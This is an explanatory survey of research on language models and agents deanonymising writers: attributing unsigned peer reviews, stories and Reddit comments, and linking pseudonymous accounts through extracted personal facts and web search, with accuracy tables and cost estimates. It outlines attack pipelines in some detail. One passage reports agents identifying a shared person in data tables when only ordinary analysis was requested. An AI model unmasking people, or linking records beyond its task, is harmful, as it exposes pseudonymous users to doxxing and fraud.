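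The texts in the other four collections all appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have been trained on them. The evidence is slightly weaker for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the study, because Anthropic released it on 9 November, after the researchers had finished collecting texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates generally cover only pretraining, and developers may use newer text in later stages. Memorisation still seems an unlikely explanation for its results, because it also did best on the private reviews, and Opus 5.5 named many authors without having trained on their texts.

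Desai and colleagues removed names, bylines, affiliations and email addresses from the texts. They left citations in, which revealed the identity of some reviewers who cited their own work. From Reddit, they used only comments of at least 200 words and excluded any that contained the username, linked to a personal page or disclosed something sensitive. They also sent the texts through a programming interface instead of a chat application. In an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person. Through the programming interface, no model refused more than 2% of the texts.

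For most collections, an answer counted only if the full name or username matched exactly. For papers, any coauthor's name counted. The ICML test also accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, which raised Fable 5.2's score from 50.2% to 55.5%.

### How often the models were right

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. The rows for public reviews and papers leave out texts that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled as AI-generated.

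| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews | 39.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 24.1 | 9.9 |
| Papers | 57.3 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 10.1 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
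| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The ICML result is the strongest evidence in the study because it covers thousands of people, none of whom volunteered or signed their reviews. Random guesses from a list of the 3,342 reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and Fable 5.2 had no list. Narayanan's program identified 20% of bloggers in 2012, but it had a profile of every candidate, and the texts were so different that the comparison is loose. ICML reviewers are unusually easy to identify, since many publish papers under their own names on the subjects they review.

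Fable 5.2 was right 78% of the time on reviews from the *Nature* family of journals. These journals tend to use prominent experts as reviewers, while the rest of the public collection includes reviews by many lesser-known researchers. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 90 reviews from these journals.

Pangram labelled about half of the public reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of those. Including them lowers Fable 5.2's accuracy on public reviews from 39% to 21%. A review written by a chatbot contains little of the reviewer's own language, and the models were told to name a human author. Having AI rewrite a person's own text protects their anonymity less than having a chatbot write it.

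The smaller private collection has a similar overall score to ICML but is weaker evidence about reviewers in general, because two senior researchers wrote 174 of its 266 ordinary reviews. Opus 5.5 named these two 66% of the time, compared with 23% for the other four people. The remaining 132 texts are meta-reviews, short summaries in which a senior reviewer weighs the other reviews. Fable 5.2 named the author of 31% of the meta-reviews and 68% of the ordinary reviews.

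On Reddit, the results depended heavily on the forum. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps their models write code. The test covered forums likely to contain long comments, so the overall figure of 31% probably doesn't apply to Reddit as a whole.

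A username is also different from a real name. Anyone who reads a Reddit comment can already see the username, so the test matters mainly for people who write elsewhere without it, for example from a second account. The study did not test this on Reddit. In the peer-review tests, by contrast, the models connected unsigned texts to real names they had probably learned from other kinds of writing, such as published papers.

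Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning effort, but in a separate test the same increase barely changed Opus 5.5's accuracy, so effort probably explains little of the gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test whose weights are public, did poorly everywhere. Desai and colleagues estimate that their work on human authors cost only about $2,700, not counting some runs.

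### Longer texts and lists of candidates

Every model was better at attributing longer texts. The stories ranged from 181 to 20,947 words, and Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, so differences in the authors' fame could account for part of the gap. The Reddit test excluded the one-line comments that make up much of social media, so the results don't show how well the models would do on them.

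A list of possible authors made the model more accurate. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers but not which papers they reviewed. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the public list and told it to choose one for each of 2,000 of the ICML reviews, which raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. With the list, the model doesn't have to come up with the name unaided, and it can ignore everyone who did not review for the conference.

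Some reviewers had asked ICML to leave their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore picked the right person for about 90% of the reviews whose author was on the list. For the 16% of reviews whose author was not listed, the instruction to choose from the list guaranteed a wrong answer, and these cases account for about two thirds of its errors. An investigator who assumes that a list is complete would accuse the wrong person whenever the real author is missing from it.

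### Why a model recognises a writer

The most plausible explanation is exposure, meaning how much writing by and about a person was in the training data. Online text often comes with its author's name, such as a byline above an article or a username above a comment. A model predicts the words after a name better if it has learned how that person writes and what they write about, so pretraining reinforces this knowledge. The same knowledge lets a model imitate some of the users it recognises.

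To name an author, the model has to go in the opposite direction, from the text to the name. Bayes' theorem, which Mosteller and Wallace used on the Federalist papers, shows how much evidence this takes. Suppose the initial odds that a particular person wrote a text are one to a million, and that knowing this person's writing improves the model's predictions by 0.05 in log-probability per token. Over 300 tokens the likelihood ratio is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, which raises the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of this person. Over 100 tokens the ratio is only $e^{5}$, or about 150, and the person is still very unlikely to be the author. If the training data contained almost nothing by or about the person, the improvement is close to zero, and even a long text provides little evidence.

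Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation, but it explains why length and exposure both matter. It also suggests why models tend to guess famous names, which have higher initial odds. One model in Adewumi and colleagues' study attributed a passage to Jonathan Swift, although he wrote none of the ten books.

### Evidence that exposure matters

AI companies do not publish their training data, so outside researchers have to estimate indirectly how much of a person's writing a model has seen. For Reddit, Desai and colleagues counted each user's posts and comments in the same subreddit from June 2025 to May 2026. The last two columns give the percentage of comments for which each model named the right user.

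| Posts and comments in the year | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13 | 7 |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33 | 18 |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54 | 29 |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69 | 36 |

For stories, they used the number of ratings an author's books had on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people without a Goodreads profile and half of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings. It named the author of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings. Ratings measure how many readers someone has, which is only a rough guide to how much of their work is in the training data.

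For the third measure, the researchers gave a model only a name or username, in a separate request, and asked it to rate how well it knew that person from 0 (unfamiliar) to 3 (very familiar). They asked twice and averaged the answers. This familiarity rating predicted the results well. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by people it rated very familiar, about 20% of stories by people it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by people it rated unknown.

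Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings for Reddit users were better than post counts at predicting which users it would identify (AUC 0.89 versus 0.78). The ratings still helped when users were about equally active. Depending on the level of activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17 to 56% of the accounts it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

The best outside predictor of Fable 5.2's success at identifying each ICML reviewer was how often the person's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Even so, the correlation was only 0.31. The correlations for numbers of papers and citations were 0.13 and 0.11. Researchers therefore can't easily judge their risk of being identified from their publication records.

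One model's ratings also predicted another model's results. Opus 5.5 named the author of 56% of stories by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated at least 1.5, but of only one of the other 135 stories. The ratings therefore probably reflect how much text about a person is available to every AI company, as well as what one model retains.

A low rating is less reliable for Reddit users. Argon rated the writers of only 85 comments at 1.5 or higher, and more than half of its correct answers were for users it had rated below 1.5. A model may associate little with a username alone, even if it can produce that username from a sample of the user's writing.

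All this evidence is correlational. Desai and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data include a particular person's writing. Very active users may be easier to recognise for reasons other than exposure, such as writing about more specialised subjects. The familiarity rating and the attribution task draw on the same knowledge in the same model, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Exposure is still the best available explanation, because accuracy rises with every measure of it and falls almost to zero when exposure is low.

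Hicke and Mimno found a similar pattern with novelists, but a writer no longer has to be famous to be recognised. Llama 3 recognised Dickens from sentences it had probably memorised, whereas Fable 5.2 can recognise a hobbyist with several hundred forum posts from a comment written after its pretraining data ended.

### More reasoning finds less familiar writers

Extra reasoning can make up for limited exposure, but it helps much less when a model has almost none. Desai and colleagues tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by each model's own familiarity ratings. These are the percentages for Fable 5.2:

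| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| A little familiar | 8 | 18 | 38 |
| Moderately familiar | 70 | 71 | 85 |
| Very familiar | 88 | 90 | 89 |

The most familiar users were easy to name at any setting. Identification improved most for users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, and the same was true for Opus 5.5 and Argon. This group had only 19 accounts for Fable 5.2, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Desai and colleagues compare the effect to answering factual questions, where other researchers have found that reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. A model that writes out intermediate steps can propose several names and check each against the text, which helps less when it would produce the right name immediately.

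The main tests probably understate what the models could do, because they used each company's default effort setting. Fable 5.2's main results used high effort, but most of its gain on slightly familiar users came between high and maximum effort. Someone willing to pay for more computation could therefore identify people whom a casual user of the same model could not.

### Who remains hard to identify

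Even the best model, Fable 5.2, failed to name most people in the public collections. It named 29% of the story authors, 26% of the Reddit users and 22% of the public reviewers at least once. Most of these people had only one text in the test, so the figures would probably rise if the model could try several texts by each person.

Writers with little public work were the hardest to name. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of only one of the 47 comments by users who had not posted in the same subreddit during the year the researchers counted. In the private reviews, junior researchers were harder to name than senior ones. A person whose work first appears online after a model's training data end should also be hard for that model to recognise, although a later model may be trained on that work.

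Many people write a lot but publish little of it under any consistent name. Their emails, private messages and school essays don't normally reach the public web, so a model has little chance to connect their style to a name. This protects them only when the model has nothing but the anonymous text. An investigator with signed samples of their writing can still compare those samples with the text, and one with web access can search for the personal details it contains.

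## Linking accounts through what their owners reveal

The facts people reveal through an anonymous account can identify them even when nobody recognises their writing. Over several years, a forum user might mention a city, an old job, a child's age and a strong opinion about an obscure film. Many people share any one of these facts, but perhaps only one person fits all four. Lermen and colleagues call such small personal facts micro-data, a term from research on databases. Matching micro-data doesn't require two samples of prose, so it can connect a forum account with many posts to a professional profile that contains little more than job titles and dates.

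### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million-dollar prize for improving its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the date of each rating. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how little an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

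Suppose the outsider knows a few films that the person rated. For each known film $i$, let $s_i(r)$ measure how closely the rating and date in record $r$ agree with what the outsider knows, and let $n_i$ be the number of subscribers who rated the film. In simplified form, the score of a record is:

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{i} \frac{s_i(r)}{\log n_i}$$

Dividing by the logarithm gives obscure films more weight, so a film that 100 subscribers rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 rated. The program accepts the record with the highest score only if it beats the runner-up by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise gives no answer. It needed such a rule because Netflix had published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so most people had no record to find.

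Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the method by taking a few ratings from a record, adding errors and searching for the record they came from. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, they could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. A few ratings were enough because viewing histories overlapped very little, and most subscribers had no close match among the others.

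Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. They found two matches, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up. For nearly all the other users, the gap was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two identities, but a coincidence would rarely produce such large gaps. Each match exposed ratings that the person had never made public, and the researchers guessed at one person's political and religious views from those ratings.

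The Netflix data was already a table of films, ratings and dates. Forum posts are unstructured text, and for years a human investigator had to read them and pick out the facts before a program could compare anything.

### Turning posts into facts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal details from what people write. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck waiting for a hook turn on the way to work. GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

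The researchers labelled 520 Reddit profiles with up to eight attributes, including location, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess agreed with their labels 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The labels were the researchers' own inferences, not facts the users had confirmed, so the test measured agreement with careful human readers. The comments also came from forums where people were likely to reveal such details. After commercial software masked names, places, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because local phrases and other context remained.

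*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that automates more of the work by dividing it among four agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tools. One plans, one collects posts, one extracts facts and one resolves contradictions between the facts. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 facts per person for a set of very active Reddit users.

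A profile does not by itself give a name, so Du and colleagues used LinkedIn's search filters to look for people who matched the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles. The search left fewer than five LinkedIn profiles for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender narrowed the search to one profile, although the researchers had no independent proof that it was the right person. They also found that users who wrote about sensitive matters, such as their health, tended to reveal less about who they were. Some people evidently take care, so the most identifiable users are a poor guide to the rest.

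### The four stages

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues combined the reading and the matching in one automatic process with four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

A language model extracts micro-data by reading an account's posts and summarising what they reveal about the writer. In one experiment, a cheaper model first discarded posts that revealed nothing. The method uses these summaries instead of a table like Netflix's, so it can work on text from almost any site.

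The search stage turns each summary into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are closest. This makes large pools affordable to search, because the more expensive models don't process most of the candidates. Embeddings are better at producing a shortlist than at identifying the true match. In the experiment with Reddit histories described below, the true match came first for about 60% of people and was in the top 15 for about 80%.

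A reasoning model then reads the shortlist and chooses the most likely candidate. It can give weight to an unusual combination of facts that appears in both accounts, or reject a candidate whose career doesn't fit. In two of the experiments, a second model checked the chosen pair more thoroughly. Checking only one pair per person kept the cost down.

Calibration gives each proposed match a confidence score, so that an attacker can keep only the best matches. Embedding similarity is a poor measure of confidence. When the researchers ranked people by how similar their closest candidate was, the ranking was barely better than chance at separating people who had a true match from people who didn't. They instead had the model output a confidence score, or had a model compare proposed matches two at a time and ranked the matches from the results. Ranking works only for an attacker trying to identify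 many people at once.

### Three matching experiments

Lermen and colleagues tested the process on three tasks in which everyone they looked for had a true match in the pool. The older method is the Netflix attack, which they adapted to each kind of data.

| Task | People sought | Pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
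| One film forum to five others | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier to later Reddit comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The first task is to find a known person's account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers knew the answers because these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their Hacker News pages. A language model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. Embedding search alone reached 26.3% recall at 90% precision, and adding the reasoning stage roughly doubled that recall.

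At 99% precision the improvement in recall looks much larger, from 4.4% to 45.1%, but these figures are less dependable than those at 90% because they depend on very few errors. A recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches, which allows only four wrong ones. The embedding search made about 43 correct matches before its first mistake. In a separate analysis of pool size, recall for the same full pool was nearly unchanged at 90% precision (55.2%), but at 99% it was 33.0% rather than 45.1%.

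The second task used only opinions about films. The researchers took people who had posted in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. A model converted the posts into film titles, estimated ratings and dates, and the researchers discarded everything else. Nearly half of these people had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and for them recall at 90% precision was 3.1%. It rose to 8.4% for people with two to four films in common, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more, a group of only 241 people.

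For the third task, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part, and discarded the year of comments between them so that the two parts wouldn't discuss the same events. They added the later comments of 5,000 other people to the pool. Embedding search found 38.3% of the matches at 90% precision. Adding the reasoning stage raised this to 47.8%, and ranking the proposed matches raised it to 67.3%. Each part contained at least 100 comments, so the results apply to people who post a lot.

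The older method had worked well on Netflix's data but scored near zero on the Hacker News task. There it had to compare lists of 332 possible attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and one side of each comparison often lacked many of them. It still ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but it had no reliable way to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method more fairly by repeating the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 subscribers. The paper compared the original method with AI agents that could run code and had only general instructions in plain language.

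With eight known ratings, the original method found about 98% of the records and GPT-5 found 99%. With two, GPT-5 found 79%, Claude 4.5 found 53%, and the original method found 56% to 60%, depending on its settings. Language models are therefore only modestly better at matching tables, and not always. Their larger advantage is that they can read ordinary text and nobody has to design a scoring formula for them.

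### Searching the open web

Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that had no fixed pool of candidates. They gave it an anonymised summary of a Hacker News account and had it search the web for the owner. It named 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision. It gave no answer in nearly all the other cases.

Two smaller tests on Reddit were less successful. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics but named five people wrongly. It identified nine of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, and made one mistake. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of these people's posts contained only generic remarks about software work. The agent also identified some scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published without their names.

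Each search cost between $1 and $4. Each correct name therefore cost about $1.50 to $6 on the Hacker News accounts and $4 to $16 on the career forum, where the agent failed more often.

These prices support what may be the most important argument in this research. A skilled investigator could have made most of the same connections, but it would have taken hours, so hardly anyone was worth the trouble. Lermen and colleagues argue that the work required was pseudonymous users' main protection, and that this protection has now largely disappeared. Earlier work supports this. Staab and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 inferred attributes 100 times more cheaply than people and 240 times faster. Du and colleagues put the cost of profiling a Twitter account at $0.59 and the time at about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour of human work.

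The argument is strongest for attackers who don't care whom they identify. A fraudster can run the process on thousands of accounts and use only the confident matches. Someone who wants to unmask one particular critic doesn't benefit from a good average across many accounts, and may spend a few dollars without learning anything.

### Larger pools

Reddit has far more users than any of these pools. To estimate what would happen at that scale, Lermen and colleagues measured recall at 90% precision for Hacker News pools of different sizes. It was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates, 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the pool size $N$:

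$$\text{recall (\%)} = 98.35 - 8.88 \log_{10} N$$

Every tenfold increase in the candidate pool lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A similar line for the split Reddit histories gives about 35% for a million.

The estimate for a million is plausible, since that is only about 11 times the largest pool tested. The estimate for 100 million is little more than a guess. On the Hacker News task, the reasoning model receives only the 100 closest candidates, and a larger pool contains more people with similar jobs and interests who could push the true match off that list. This may not happen at the steady rate assumed in the formula. A larger shortlist could help but would cost more.

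### Were these people too easy to find?

The main objection to the Hacker News results is that people who link to their LinkedIn profile from their Hacker News page aren't trying to stay anonymous, so they have little reason to keep their employer or city out of their comments. Removing the link afterwards doesn't make those comments any more cautious. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for people who want to stay anonymous. But they reply that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same, because a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more mistakes on an ordinary profile. They therefore argue that when the system does name someone, it will probably be right.

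That conclusion doesn't hold at every confidence setting. On 1,000 accounts like those in the Hacker News test, the setting with 90% precision would give about 540 right answers and 60 wrong ones. If cautious people were ten times harder to find and the number of wrong answers stayed the same, there would be 54 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so more than half of the identifications would be false. The setting with 99% precision would give about 450 right answers and 5 wrong ones in the original test. Under the same assumptions, it would give 45 right and 5 wrong for the cautious group, which is still 90% precision. The reply is therefore a good reason to look at the strictest setting, although the measurements there are also the least stable.

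The two Reddit experiments avoid part of the problem because they didn't select people who had linked their accounts. But both halves of each history came from one account, whose owner had no reason to keep them apart. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that nobody in either kind of test was actively trying to remain anonymous. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may avoid mentioning their usual hobbies. The film experiment may be the best guide to a person who guards personal details but talks freely about one interest, and its recall was by far the lowest.

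Memorisation is another possible weakness. Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the models' training data, so a model might already associate an account with its owner. Lermen and colleagues take the improvement in results from higher reasoning effort as evidence that the models were working out matches instead of recalling them. This evidence now looks weaker, because Desai and colleagues have since found that more reasoning also helps models name writers they have only weakly memorised.

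### Later tests

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, separated what models had memorized from what they found by searching. They selected 822 people who had invited questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page about their work. A model wrote a fictional interview with each person from facts on those pages, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. This gave them anonymous transcripts of people whose identities they knew. They kept pages from the original Reddit forum out of the search results.

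The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the transcripts. Two of the five used models with public weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Without web search, these two and a third open model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named the right person in 15% to 28% of transcripts, so memory accounts for a substantial share of the successes. Search mainly increased the number of people the models could name confidently. Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39% of transcripts with search and 12% without it, and its confident answers were about equally reliable either way.

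The results also support using a model's stated confidence to judge which names are likely to be right. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence. However, the reliability of each label varies by model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 44% of the names marked as high confidence were right, compared with 97% of those marked as very high. An attacker would need to test a model on cases with known answers to find out which labels to trust.

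AgentDoxx does not resolve the objection about cautious people, because everyone in it had a public page and the interviews contained facts from that page. This makes a search more likely to succeed than it would be for someone with little presence online.

Ko and colleagues tested an agent with web access on real search histories from people who hadn't expected an audience. The internet company AOL had released the histories in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. The researchers removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. In ten cases, they could support the identity the agent proposed with public evidence. They had chosen unusually revealing histories from about 1.6 million, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the average user could be identified, and nobody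 had a list of true names to check the proposed identities against. It does show that people in data released 20 years ago can become easier to identify as the tools improve.

An agent may also link people when nobody has asked it to. In artificial tests, each agent received two tables of ten records, with exactly one person in both, and a request for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these tests and GPT-5 in 13%. Finding one overlap between two short tables is easy, and the questions required information from both, so matching records was a natural way to answer them. GPT-5 completed most of the tasks without naming anyone, which suggests that it wasn't the only way.

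## How much comes from style and how much from content

Linking accounts through micro-data relies on content, while Delta relies on style. Most methods that use language models rely on some of each. A model that names the author of a forum post may have used the writer's punctuation, their opinions about compilers, or both.

If an anonymous writer has software rewrite a post in neutral prose, the style changes but the content stays, so this offers little protection when the content gives the writer away. An investigator whose method relies mainly on topics may fail to identify an author who changes subject.

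Style and content overlap. A fondness for the word "heuristic", for example, is a habit of style, but it also hints at the writer's profession. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the two can be separated at all. Experiments can still hold one roughly constant and observe the effect on identification.

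### Tests that change the subject

In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell English translations of the Bible apart. All the translations cover the same passages, so the researchers could control how much content overlapped between translations in the training data.

One network was trained on different passages from each of two translations. It identified the right translation 94.9% of the time when the test data followed the same pattern, but only 55.3% of the time when both translations covered the same passages (guessing would give 50%). A network trained on the same passages from both translations scored 86 to 89% on every version of the test. Style was enough to tell the translations apart, but the networks learned to use it only when content did not distinguish the translations in training.

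Researchers can also control for content by hiding it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) describes POSNoise, which replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their parts of speech. "The nervous pilot landed on a frozen lake" becomes "The ADJECTIVE NOUN VERB on a ADJECTIVE NOUN". Masking also removes some style, such as a preference for "commence" over "begin".

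A harder test is to match unaltered texts by the same person that differ in both subject and genre. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used texts that people had written for HIATUS, a research programme run by a US intelligence agency. In one case, the system was given one person's instructions for making a curtain tie-back and had to find the same person's news article about an earthquake. The pool contained tens of thousands of authors, including some who had written about crafts or the news. The table shows the percentage of searches that placed a text by the right author in the top eight results.

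| Method | Long texts | Medium texts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings of meaning | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| LUAR | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| Earlier cross-genre network | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| New system based on a language model | 48.3 | 68.4 |

Methods that match content were useless here, as intended. LUAR did poorly even though it had scored highest on the retrieval test in STEB, where texts by the same author could share a topic. Topic is probably not the only reason, because LUAR takes only short excerpts as input and works best with several texts by each person.

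The new system did much better because its developers trained it for this situation, using the two least similar texts by each of nearly 200,000 authors so that matching subjects would not help. But when all the wrong candidates in one stage of training resembled the query in subject, the model learned to prefer any text about something else. It then did worse than the simpler search whose results it was supposed to improve.

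These results show that writing style can identify people across very different kinds of text, but not that a chatbot asked to compare two texts relies on style. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier studies of prompted models, including the one by Huang, Chen and Shu, did not test different genres. Those models may have succeeded partly because people tend to return to the same topics.

### ECHO

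*ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) measured the evidence from style and from content separately on a realistic task, linking an anonymous peer review to the reviewer's own conference submission. Many conferences require researchers who submit papers to review other people's, so the reviewer of one paper is often an author of another. A correct link narrows the reviewer's identity to that other paper's authors.

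Wang and Luo needed reviews whose authors they knew, so they used F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their names. They removed names and other direct identifiers from 298 reviews by 256 people. For each review, ECHO ranked papers from the same broad research area (a median of 414 per review), one of them by the reviewer. It compared the review with each paper's title, abstract and published author response to reviewers.

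Most of a review is about somebody else's paper, so the content channel has to detect what comes from the reviewer, such as favourite methods and technical terms. This channel combines 44 measures of similarity in meaning, vocabulary and character sequences. The style channel has only two measures. One compares 122 features, including punctuation, function words and hedges, after masking about half of the words. The other is an authorship embedding of the unmasked text, which may also reflect the topic. A statistical model combines the channels to rank the candidates, and a language model then adjusts the order of the top 20.

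With GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, ECHO ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. Random ranking would put it in the top ten 5.3% of the time. With the stronger GPT-6 Astra, ECHO ranked the right paper first for 56.4% of reviews. Neither model could exceed 67.4%, because the right paper was missing from the list of 20 for the other reviews. When Astra instead scored every candidate for 20 of the reviews, it put the right paper in the top ten for 19 of them, at a cost of $228.

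To compare the channels, Wang and Luo calculated how much each one raised the probability of the right paper $c^*$ above a uniform guess among $N$ candidates:

$$I = \log_2 N + \log_2 P(c^*)$$

Each bit of information doubles the probability given to the right paper. The content channel provided 1.12 bits, multiplying that probability by about 2.2, and the style channel provided 0.43 bits, multiplying it by about 1.3. Singling out one of 414 papers requires 8.7 bits. These figures are more useful for comparing the channels than for predicting accuracy, since the two channels together put the right paper in the top ten for 58.7% of reviews before the language model read anything.

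Other results also suggest that content was stronger. Using only the content channel, ECHO put the right paper in the top ten for 59.4% of reviews, compared with 48.3% using only the style channel. Content probably contributed to the second figure too, because Wang and Luo kept the language model in both tests. The masked features alone, the study's purest measure of style, reached 19.5%, nearly four times chance, but the best single embedding of meaning reached 43.6%.

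LUAR lost most of its accuracy on masked text, which Wang and Luo take as evidence that it relies largely on topic. But masked text is also very different from LUAR's training data, and that difference may explain part of the loss.

### What rewriting removed

Wang and Luo then had GPT-6 Luna rewrite the reviews in two ways. The light version corrected the grammar and improved clarity but mostly kept the wording. The heavy version put every point into neutral academic English.

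| Review | Ranked first | Top ten | Content (bits) | Style (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 | 0.17 |

Heavy rewriting removed 60% of the information in the style channel but only 3% in the content channel. ECHO still ranked the right paper in the top ten for half the reviews. An investigator who expected rewriting could probably do better by giving style less weight, but Wang and Luo did not try this.

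The bits do not fully explain the fall in first-place rankings, most of which came from light rewriting that barely changed either channel. Perhaps the language model had used spelling mistakes and small quirks of grammar that the channels did not capture and that even light correction removes. If so, style matters more for picking out one person than for producing a shortlist.

The study may also exaggerate the role of content. F1000 covers many disciplines, so papers in one of its eight broad areas differ more in subject than submissions to a single conference. The reviews also kept any citations of the reviewer's own work, which rewriting would preserve. Style might be a weaker clue at a conference, because a whole team usually writes the response to reviewers, whereas Wang and Luo could check that the reviewer had written the response they used.

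### Topic and self-citation when a model names an author

ECHO compares texts, but a model that names an author from memory could be relying on the topic alone, without recognising anyone's style. Desai and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers about language technology. Given five keywords and asked for two researchers who worked on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when the model was given the full text and asked who wrote it.

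A broad topic is not enough to identify a paper's authors, but the gains from adding the abstract and full text don't isolate the effect of style. An abstract describes the research much more precisely than five keywords, and it is also a sample of the authors' prose. The full text adds more prose, along with citations and technical details. The sample is also small, with the three percentages representing 4, 18 and 26 papers.

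The same test on public peer reviews gave a clearer result. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time from the review itself. Almost all the useful evidence was therefore in what the reviewer wrote, though that includes their expertise and opinions as well as their style.

Self-citation is the most obvious clue of this kind, because reviewers often recommend their own papers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that did not. People who cite themselves may also have published more, so the citation may not account for the whole difference. The 17% is low partly because many of the reviews were AI-generated. Excluding these roughly doubled the equivalent figure for Gemini 4 Argon, from 12.5% to 24.6%.

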